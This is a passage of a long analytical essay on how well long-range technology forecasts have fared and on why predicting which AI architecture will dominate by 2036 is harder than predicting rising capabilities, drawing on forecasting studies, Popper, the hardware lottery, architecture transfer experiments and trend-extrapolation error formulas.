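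Simon and Newell's chess forecast fits that conclusion, since it was right about the event and wrong about the date. Its date was too early, which is less typical, because Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it. Quantitative methods may look more accurate than they are, because people can use them only where there are past data to extrapolate, and such subjects may be easier to forecast by any method.

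This study counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2026 for 2036, the event would have to happen between 2033 and 2039. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this rule, 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those with horizons of eleven years or more. Ten-year forecasts are at the far end of the more accurate group, and the true decline is presumably more gradual than a fall of 24 points between the tenth year and the eleventh.

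Kott and Perconti, who work at the US Army Research Laboratory, found far higher accuracy in their own study. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in the fields they knew, from 0 for entirely false to 1 for entirely true, and the average grade was 0.76.

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent comes from what each study counted as success. Kott and Perconti asked whether the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, and they accepted a qualified prototype, an experimental system in use or a product on sale. If a 1996 forecast said a device would appear in 2020 and it appeared in 2003, Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast true, but Fye and colleagues would mark it false because their window would run only from about 2013 to 2027.

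The distinction between existence and adoption matters at least as much for architectures. Developers have already built language models without attention layers, so a forecast that such models will exist would pass Kott and Perconti's test today, but a forecast that they will be dominant in 2036 could still prove wrong.

Kott and Perconti reported three different accuracy figures for the same graded statements. The average grade was 76 per cent, 81 per cent of the statements (66 of 81) were at least half true, and 89 per cent pointed to a direction of research that was still active and promising. Counting only the statements that scored above one half would have given a lower figure of 73 per cent (59 of 81).

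Many of the original authors had hedged, writing for example that a technology might become available if some line of research made enough progress. For consistency, Kott and Perconti replaced such sentences with a flat statement that the technology would be available by 2020. They therefore graded predictions that the authors hadn't quite made. An author who wrote only that something was possible was credited for a hit or penalized for a miss, as if they had predicted it would happen.

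The list also contains forecasts that contradict each other. One source expected electromagnetic guns on an aerial gunship, while another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform. There is a similar pair about laser weapons. At most one forecast in each pair can be right, and these four statements are among only nine in the category of weapons fired at visible targets, which did worst:

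| Category | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

The three categories about information averaged 0.87, and the four about physical effects averaged 0.65. The contradictory pairs explain some of this difference, but there are too few of them to explain all of it.

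Japan's much larger programme of expert surveys also shows the effect of the judging rule. About every five years since 1970, the government has asked specialists when a long list of technologies will arrive, up to 30 years ahead. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), about 70 per cent of the topics from the first five surveys had come true at least in part. Far fewer had come true in full about 20 years after each survey, apparently 28 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the fifth. Most of the successes are therefore partial, and the programme looks mostly unsuccessful if only full realisation counts. A 2026 study of the transport topics in Japan's surveys put their average accuracy at 25 per cent at most.

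These surveys use the Delphi method, in which the experts see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that the second round narrowed the range of expected dates to around five years on about half of the topics. On about a fifth, it moved the median date, usually later by two or three years. Between rounds the experts learn only what their colleagues think, so a narrower range doesn't mean they know more about the date.

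A small American study illustrates how little some of the higher accuracy rates mean. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 exercise with 18 scenarios for mental health care. The forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts (72 per cent) had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

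### Vague wording, missing baselines and odd judging rules

Muehlhauser looked for a study showing how far to trust forecasts ten or more years out, and did not find one. He explains why the studies he considered fell short in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

Many forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how accurate those had to be. Another forecast was that a central data store with wide access would exist by 1991. Whether the early internet counts depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or a billion. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast gave the number of cities that would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers who checked it had to interpolate because their sources had no figures for that year.

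Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are. Kahn and Wiener's passing remark about agreement is more than most forecasters provide, but it can be read in two ways.

There is also usually no baseline for comparison. Anyone can achieve a high success rate by forecasting easy things, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Judging whether Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent shows skill would require knowing how other informed people in 1967 would have rated the same hundred items, but nobody collected those ratings.

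Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. Few forecasting exercises included a plan for checking the results, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent ones ever checked.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a study, Mullins (2018), from researchers behind the Fye count to get better evidence. The researchers aimed to grade at least 400 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Muehlhauser found that the judging rule spoiled the results because it treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in a certain year, when many were not claims of that kind.

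A 1975 forecast, for example, correctly described which antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2 per cent in 1990. Most people would call that close to the real figure of 58.5 per cent, but this forecast failed too. The share had reached 55 per cent in 1985, five years early, and the rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years on a twelve-year forecast.

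The same rule could also make forecasts look too accurate. One forecast stated that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. A forecast of this type has no date of first occurrence, yet the study gave many of them a timing error of zero. The statement that leading language models will still use attention in 2036 has the same form, and a rule designed to time first occurrences could not grade it sensibly.

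### Specialists on bombs and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, avoids several of these problems, although its subject is politics and only partly technology. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked forecasters for numerical probabilities on questions that would have definite answers 5, 10 and 25 years later, such as whether a given country would test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one, or whether a given border would change or a region secede. All the answers were known by 2022.

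Specialists predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons more accurately than well-educated people from other fields. Their average Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the others. The specialists' scores worsened from about 0.02 for forecasts five years ahead to 0.05 for forecasts 25 years ahead, but stayed better than the others' scores.

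Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a gap small enough to be chance, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with the horizon. The forecasts still contained some information, because both groups did better than a baseline that gave every border the average rate of change, even though the baseline was given the true average in advance.

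Tetlock and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. Well-understood engineering determines what a country needs to build a bomb, while nobody has comparable principles for predicting when a border will change. This explanation is plausible, but the two domains differ in many other ways.

The study had only 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them specialists on proliferation, and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance, and 65 per cent of all the answers were zero. The researchers warn against sweeping conclusions, but the study does refute the strong claim that no forecast 25 years out can be better than guesswork.

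A weaker claim, that experts fall to chance level after about five years, is also less well supported than its popularity suggests. It comes from Tetlock's earlier, larger project. Muehlhauser looked up the figures and found that experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by roughly 15 percentage points on questions one or two years out and 16 points on longer-range questions, mostly three to five years out. Their ability to tell what would happen from what would not fell somewhat more but did not vanish.

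### Karnofsky's defence of the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has drawn a more favourable conclusion from the record. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) responds to people who dismiss long-range thinking about AI by arguing that past futurists did badly. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three are famous for their novels, so he wasn't selecting people remembered for being right.

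Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right and Heinlein closer to 35 per cent, often looking 30 years or more ahead. Karnofsky thought Heinlein's record was bad but Asimov's was very impressive, because many of Asimov's correct predictions did not seem obvious when he made them. He also argued that it is unfair to judge present-day AI forecasts by these records, since the novelists put far less work into their predictions.

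Karnofsky concedes that Muehlhauser's point about baselines applies here. He has no benchmark for "fine", so he invites readers to judge for themselves how hard the predictions were. But they are judging with hindsight, when correct predictions about computers all look natural.

Another reply is that the result may depend on whose forecasts are graded. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu assessed futurists from Wikipedia's list and concluded that every one he assessed had a poor record. Luu's and Karnofsky's results cover different people and come from different graders, so neither refutes the other. Karnofsky has shown that thoughtful amateurs can be right about half the time on questions they choose themselves, but not that anyone could have known in advance which forecasts would be right. A person who has to act on one particular forecast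 needs to know that.

### What machines would do and how they would work

Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other fields. This finding may not extend to forecasts about AI architecture, because "computing" covers both what machines will do and how they will do it, while architecture concerns only how.

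Albright's explanation is that computing had long-running trends of rising capability and falling cost, which people could already see in 1967. Computing forecasts may also have done well because a forecast that something will exist by 2000 comes true even if it arrives in 1980, so forecasters can be right about a field that moves faster than they expected. The economist John Kay went through the same list and noted that much of it had never come about, such as undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities. He thought electronics was the only area where someone projecting past progress forward in 1966 would have expected too little.

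The items are mostly about uses. One of the best-rated was "pervasive business use of computers", which would be just as true however the computers worked. Another was cheap, high-capacity communication, local and worldwide, with the means given in brackets only as a possibility, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Kahn and Wiener also listed home computers that would run the household and communicate with the outside world, without describing their design.

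Some successful items do name a mechanism, such as satellite broadcasting and the many uses of lasers, but these devices already existed in 1967. The first laser dates from 1960, and satellites were relaying television by 1962. Kahn and Wiener foresaw that people would use these inventions widely, which is a real achievement but different from foreseeing an invention.

Where forecasters of the time did describe how computing would be organised, they did less well. Kahn and Wiener expected homes and businesses to use time-shared computers and pay by the meter. Writing in Daedalus, the sociologist Daniel Bell expected tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices, connected to "giant central computers" that would provide library services, information and shopping. By 2000 people did look things up and shop through a screen. They did so on hundreds of millions of machines with processors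 of their own, which became cheap after Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971. (Remote data centres have since brought back part of Bell's picture, so a later grader might be kinder to him.)

The military forecasts show some of the same pattern. The sensing category, which averaged 0.95, includes the forecast that an unmanned sensor would process data on board and recognise targets. Making that forecast in the 1990s did not require knowing that neural networks would become the usual way to recognise objects. Several of the physical forecasts did specify a mechanism, such as a vehicle running on hydrogen fuel cells or an aircraft with tilting rotors, and most assessors gave the tilting rotors half marks. But the pattern has exceptions. The electronic warfare forecasts specify microwave beams and electromagnetic pulses, and that category averaged 0.94. The forecast of human hibernation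 on Kahn and Wiener's list specified only a capability, and it failed completely.

So the good record in computing comes mainly from forecasts about uses. It contains too few forecasts about internal design to show how well people predict that. It also leaves out every invention that the forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti regard this omission as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and one common to the whole literature. A forecaster who graded the prospects of every neural network design in print in 2016 would have left out the transformer, and none of these scoring methods would have lowered the forecaster's score for it.

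## Why a new architecture is harder to foresee than a rising capability

A forecaster in 2016 could not have named the transformer, but could have predicted, correctly, that computers would translate much better within ten years.

A rising capability is easier to foresee than a new architecture partly because any of several designs could produce it. Suppose five groups each back a different design, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of reaching some standard of translation by a given date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, about 83 per cent. A forecaster who must also name the first design to succeed has about a 17 per cent chance of being right. Real designs share obstacles, so their chances aren't independent and both figures could be much lower. But if the five designs are equally likely to be first, the chance of naming the right one is still a fifth of the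 chance that any succeeds.

This sum also assumes that the forecaster has a complete list of candidates. Popper gave a reason to think that nobody can have one.

### Popper's argument from future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) Popper attacked the belief that laws of history let us predict a society's future. His main target was Marxism, but the argument is general. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, a critical essay from a free-market think tank, sets it out in three steps:

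1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is easy to accept for AI, since the designs that companies use in 2036 will depend on what researchers discover before then. The second needs defending, and Popper argued that anyone who could work out today a result that science will reach in 2031 would already have that result, so it would no longer be a future discovery. He applied this argument to any scientific predictor, human or not, so it also covers computers.

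Yet astronomers predict eclipses years ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains how Popper accounted for this. Scientific laws normally give conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can make an unconditional prophecy, that Y will take place, because they also know that the conditions hold. They know where the sun, earth and moon are, and nothing is likely to disturb them. Popper held that long-term prophecies of this kind work only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent".

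Changes in AI architecture are hard to forecast because chip supplies and investors' moods affect the research from outside, its methods change every year, and the replacement of recurrent networks by transformers happened only once. Researchers can still make conditional predictions, such as that full attention will take four times as much computation if a text doubles in length, but they can't infer from this whether developers in 2036 will accept the extra computation.

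Popper also warned against treating trends as laws. Unlike a universal law, a trend describes one stretch of history and can reverse when the conditions behind it change. By this standard, a flat assertion that benchmark scores will keep rising is a prophecy too, so his argument alone doesn't show that capabilities are easier to foresee than architectures. They are easier to foresee because people can describe a capability before anyone knows how to produce it.

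### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold the argument as a story in *After Virtue* (1981), crediting the example to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person explains the rim, the hub and the axle, then realizes that the prediction has failed because describing the wheel meant inventing it. MacIntyre limits the point to inventions that depend on a radically new concept, which no one can predict in detail without working out the concept first.

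For many inventions, predicting the design in detail doesn't seem to amount to inventing it. Engineers can describe a fusion power station at length without being able to build one that supplies electricity to a grid. Neural architectures are more like the wheel, for which a good description is most of what a carpenter needs. A page or so of equations defines a transformer's layers, and a competent programmer can turn them into a working model, so anyone who had predicted the transformer in that much detail in 2016 would have invented it.

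The Stone Age forecaster could have avoided the problem with a vaguer prediction about capability, such as that someone would soon find an easier way to move heavy loads. As a modern example, the essay in Mises Wire mentions that some people predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set.

The essay objects that Popper's second premise rests on his definition of "future knowledge" as what people will know later and don't know now. Nobody can have such knowledge today, but this doesn't show that there will be any. The essay compares this to a professor telling a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but the students may still know every answer. And if someone did predict a discovery correctly, it wouldn't count as future knowledge under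 Popper's definition.

I think this objection works against Popper's claim to have proved his conclusion by logic alone. But it does little to help someone forecast architectures, because the essay also says that past discoveries often came as a surprise and that more probably will. The essay's second objection is more useful. Even a sound version of Popper's argument would show only that we can't know every important development in advance, so we might still know some.

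Popper's argument rules out less than his conclusion suggests. A forecaster in 2026 can't write down the equations of a design that nobody will think of until 2031. But they can predict that some new design will appear, since that doesn't require describing it, and they can judge designs that already exist.

The dominant architecture of 2036 may already be published. Katharopoulos and colleagues published their version of linear attention in 2020, and MiniMax used linear attention in a very large open model in January 2025. If a delay of about five years were typical, many of the designs that will matter in 2031 would already be public, and Popper's argument would apply mainly to the second half of the decade. One case can't show that such a delay is typical, and the transformer became dominant much faster. A company may also already be using a design it hasn't published, which is a problem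 for outside forecasters that Popper's argument doesn't cover.

### The hardware lottery

Even a complete list of designs would not show which one people will adopt. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that ideas in computer science have often won for reasons other than merit. She used "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

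Her earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a machine that in theory could carry out any computation. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. Others rediscovered its main ideas about a century later, when electronics made those ideas workable.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had back-propagation and networks with many layers by the end of the 1980s, but these were poorly suited to ordinary processors, which carried out instructions one after another and fetched data from memory over a single channel. Training a network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which involves huge numbers of small calculations that can be done at the same time. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for games and animation, work this way, and researchers started training networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker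 compares a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, with one from 2013 that did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. A lack of suitable hardware therefore explains part of the long delay after Minsky and Papert's book.

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which made it easy to write logical rules and awkward to write neural networks. Hooker thinks this helped symbolic AI stay popular. She also lists Japan's Fifth Generation machines among the period's specialized hardware that suited logic but didn't help neural networks.

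Hooker's most recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design for recognising images that was meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts fit into wholes. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips tuned for matrix multiplication. She argues that researchers who depend on such chips have trouble finding out whether capsule networks are better than other designs, though she doesn't claim that they are.

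The transformer fits the pattern because it can be trained in parallel, which suits these chips. Linear attention became a serious alternative only after researchers could train it in parallel too. MiniMax dropped it in 2025, partly because the software for it was still immature.

Chip makers tend to reinforce such an advantage. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and wrote that the investment pays off only if the chip's intended use lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for models that people already run, which makes those models even cheaper. Over ten years, though, that pace allows three or more generations of chips. The architecture that suits the hardware of 2026 may not suit the hardware of 2036, so forecasting architecture that far ahead requires forecasting chips as well.

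Hooker concedes that the main weakness of her thesis is that we can't rerun history with different hardware. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done well on chips made for them. "Better" is also hard to define without considering hardware, because people are better served by a design that trains in a week on chips they own than by one that would train in a day on chips nobody makes.

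Other writers accept the lottery but disagree about its effects. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that it can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that work on existing machines, as happened when deep learning moved to graphics chips. The article also warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available and so helping to create a market for them. If that is right, researchers have some control over which methods the lottery favours, which is good for research but makes the outcome no easier to predict.

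### Why results from small models mislead

Training a large model costs so much that researchers try new designs on small ones first. Most of the published results a forecaster sees therefore come from small models, and the best design at one size may not be the best at another.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that design A has an error of 10 × C^(−0.05) and design B has an error of 12 × C^(−0.06), where C is the amount of computation used in training. A starts with the lower error, but B improves faster. Their errors are equal when C^0.01 = 1.2, which means C = 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million units. A does better in every test below that size, even though B is better at every larger size. If B's first number were 13 instead of 12, the curves would cross at 1.3¹⁰⁰, or about 250 billion units, which is about 3,000 times as much computation. A small error in measuring the curves can therefore move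 the predicted crossing by years.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested whether published improvements to the transformer still work when other people implement them. They reimplemented more than 40 modifications in one codebase and compared them with a plain transformer of 223 million parameters, keeping the training settings fixed. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor changes, or made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team was using. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

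Fixed settings may have been unfair to designs that need different ones. The team tried 25 configurations of one such design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Of these, 23 still did worse than the plain model, according to Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*.

Looking back from 2026, the 2021 results had some predictive value. Two of the minor changes that helped, a gated activation function and a simpler way of normalising a layer's numbers, are now standard in open models. Mixture-of-experts layers also helped, and many of the largest open models now use them. But other designs that helped never caught on, including two versions of the Synthesizer, which replaces ordinary attention scores. A test like this can narrow a list of existing designs without showing which one will be widely adopted.

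In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) also varied model size, training ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They found that the best architecture could change with scale. One example is the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced in 2019. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, its small version beat the plain transformer by 66.2 to 65.3, but at around 220 million parameters it lost by 70.5 to 74.0. Overall, the plain transformer improved most reliably with size, although it wasn't the best at every size.

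The same study shows how a correct result can support a bad forecast. One of the ten was Performer, an early form of linear attention. Its prediction measure improved by only 2.7 per cent from the base to the large model, compared with 8.4 per cent for the plain transformer. Tay and colleagues called this a concerning trend for linear-time attention. Four years later, five of the eleven leading open models in Tan and colleagues' sample relied mostly on linear-attention layers. Those models have better update rules than Performer and keep some full attention, so they don't contradict the 2022 measurements. But extending the result for Performer to linear attention in general would have repeated Rutherford's mistake.

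Small tests can also understate an architecture's advantage. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale tests of individual innovations, together with figures from other papers, accounted for a factor of less than 100. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing LSTMs, then the standard recurrent networks, with transformers, whose advantage grew with scale. Part of this result depends on extrapolation beyond the models they trained. If it holds, the most valuable architecture change of that period would have looked fairly modest in a small experiment.

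### A new test of the same question in 2026

Zhao and colleagues, who work at Tencent, repeated the 2021 study with newer modifications and larger models. They trained a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions on the same data with the same settings, then compared average scores on 12 tests. (Their headline count of 20 includes the baseline.)

Three runs of the unmodified baseline, differing only in their random starting point and the order of the data, varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than twice that standard deviation. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. After a correction for this, only two improvements remained: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which changes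 where the model normalises its numbers.

The team then moved to 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm failed in all three attempts because its training became unstable at about the same point each time. Softpick still beat the baseline, but fell from first to sixth among the seven promising modifications that completed training. The new leader was a combination whose effect had been indistinguishable from noise at the smaller size. All seven stayed above the baseline, so the smaller test correctly predicted the direction of the effect. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because all seven comparisons use the same single run of the larger baseline, and a low score in that run would have inflated every gain. Still, chance alone seems unlikely to explain gains of 0.9 to 1.7 points.

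In some cases, a model's error in predicting text was an even worse guide for forecasters. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which weights each token independently of the others, raised this error by only 2.4 per cent but cut the model's average test score by 16 percentage points.

These results may not hold in much larger models. Attention Residuals, a method from Moonshot's Kimi team, lets a layer draw on the outputs of earlier layers. It lost six points in the Tencent test, but the Kimi team reported benefits in a large mixture-of-experts model. The difference could come from scale, the training settings or the particular version that Zhao and colleagues implemented.

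### Automated searches for architectures

AI systems can now propose and test designs themselves. The best-known example is ASI-Arch, described in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*). Its language models suggest a change to a linear-attention design, write the code, train the model, analyse the result and use that analysis to suggest the next change.

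The system ran 1,773 experiments on models of 20 million parameters. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design, and passed the other filters. The team retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and called 105 of those "state-of-the-art". *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which gives the same counts of rounds and designs, makes the more modest claim that the 105 "surpassed the DeltaNet baseline". The team then trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The best beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 percentage points across 14 accuracy tests, while the human-designed Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34.

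The paper's tables give several reasons for caution. The other four finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.75, 0.57, 0.44 and 0.07 points, and the weakest of them did worse than Mamba2. The five finalists gained an average of 0.29 points on six tests that the search hadn't used, compared with 0.77 on the tests it had used. A single test can also change these averages a lot. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor to DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, and most of that gap came from one set of yes-or-no questions.

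The new designs also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory. Some of their advantage might disappear if the models were compared at equal training time instead of equal data. The comparison included no transformer with full attention, so it does not show whether any of the 105 could replace one.

Xu and colleagues present the steady growth in the number of successful designs as evidence that more computing power reliably brings more discoveries. But the number of successes grows just as steadily in any process with a constant success rate, such as rolling a die and counting the sixes. A forecaster needs to know how fast the best design improves and whether the improvement holds in large models.

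The search also stayed close to known ideas. When the team had a language model classify where the components of the 105 designs came from, it traced 48.6 per cent to published research, 44.8 per cent to the system's earlier experiments and 6.6 per cent to original ideas. The team regards this as sensible in a specialised field, and it may well be. But all 1,773 experiments were variations on linear attention, so we can learn little from them about whether such a system could come up with something as different as the transformer was in 2017. The Russian technology site iXBT ended its otherwise enthusiastic report, *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей*, by noting that the result covers one area and a chosen set of tests.

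A newer search used a much stronger model and far fewer experiments. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering, and let them share results over 80 rounds. They trained 63 candidates at 150 million parameters. A linear-attention layer uses a matrix as its memory, and the best candidate, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector that contributes the same information to every query. When the layer's prediction is wrong, the vector changes first and the matrix then corrects the remaining error.

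At 1.3 billion parameters, this design still beat its starting point, Gated DeltaNet-2, in every category of test, which is better evidence of transfer than most new designs have. But the margins changed with model size. Its lead in finding planted facts in a text shrank from 4.0 points to 0.4, while a deficit of 0.3 points on common-sense questions became a lead of 1.9. The rankings of the human-designed models also changed. Gated DeltaNet-2 had the best common-sense score of the four designs at the smaller size and the worst at the larger.

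The choice of test affected what the agents found. During the search, a quick version of the fact-finding test showed a gain of 21 points, but the full test at the same model size showed only 4. A separate search rewarded only text prediction. Its winner predicted one of two text collections much better but did worse on the other, and on reasoning and fact-finding.

The hardware lottery also affects these systems. Liu and colleagues rejected any design that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, and ASI-Arch stopped any run that was less than half as fast as the baseline. Both rules save money, but they also exclude designs that might do well on chips nobody has built yet.

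Popper's argument still applies when agents automate research, because they invent new designs sooner rather than predict them in advance. If they speed up research, the ten years to 2036 will contain more discoveries that nobody can describe today. Forecasting that new designs will appear then becomes safer, but naming the one that will win becomes riskier.

Generating candidates also takes much less compute than testing them at scale. ASI-Arch used about 20,000 GPU hours, and its largest models had 1.3 billion parameters. MiniMax's M2 has more than 170 times as many. Someone would have to train one of the 105 designs at that size to find out whether it works there. MiniMax saw the weaknesses of its own hybrid only at larger scale.

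## Trends and base rates

No one has the resources to test every candidate design at scale, but forecasters can use trend extrapolation and base rates without knowing about any particular design. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the price of solar panels, into the future. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in a stated class of past cases. Trends suit questions about capability, and base rates suit questions about whether a dominant architecture will be replaced.

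### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, or grow by about 40 per cent a year. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more broadly for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. The cost after t years is p = p₀e^(μt), where p₀ is today's cost and μ is negative when the cost is falling. If μ is −0.10, the cost after ten years is 37 per cent of today's.

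Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of aircraft, predicts cost from the total number of units ever made instead of from time. Each time that total doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20 and the 1,000th aeroplane costs $100,000, the 2,000th costs $80,000 and the 4,000th costs $64,000. The formula is p = Bx^(−w), where p is the cost of a unit, x is total production to date, B is a constant and w is about 0.32 in this example.

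Moore's law ties falling costs to time and Wright's law ties them to total production, so only Moore's law would predict a further fall if the factories closed. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that the two laws can still be compatible. If total production doubles every two years, a 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling is also a 20 per cent fall every two years, so both laws give the same curve. Past data therefore often can't show which law is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both and found that their errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction.

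Extrapolating a few years ahead can work very well. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and every count from 2014 to 2018 fell inside their forecast range. The review also describes a comparison for six energy technologies, in which expert forecasts and forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to show costs falling more slowly than they did.

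### How large the error of a trend forecast should be

A sceptic can always ask why a trend should continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, answered with a formula for how wrong such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

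yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The shocks accumulate, so a year of unusually slow progress leaves the cost higher in every later year than it would otherwise have been. Someone who fits a straight line to the logarithms of the cost assumes instead that a bad year has no lasting effect.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extends that drift from the latest cost. There are two sources of error. Each future shock has variance K², so τ years of them have variance τK². The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies this variance by τ². Together they give:

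variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Once the horizon is longer than the record, most of the variance comes from having misjudged the rate.

For a ten-year forecast based on nine yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 100/9, or 21.1. Its square root is 4.6, so the typical error is 4.6 times a typical yearly shock. But the forecaster has to estimate K from the same nine changes, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 8/6 here. This raises the total to 28.1 and the typical error to 5.3 times a typical yearly shock.

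For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15. With nine yearly changes and the simpler figure of 4.6 yearly shocks, the typical ten-year error is 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of two. The central forecast is a price at 37 per cent of today's, with a range of 18 to 73 per cent at one standard deviation either side. A longer record narrows this range, but even with a perfectly known drift, the typical error would be √10, or 3.2, yearly shocks.

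Farmer and Lafond then tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each one, they forecast later years in the record from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the five yearly changes before each date. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. If errors follow a normal curve, the formula's 95 per cent band would contain only about 83 per cent of outcomes.

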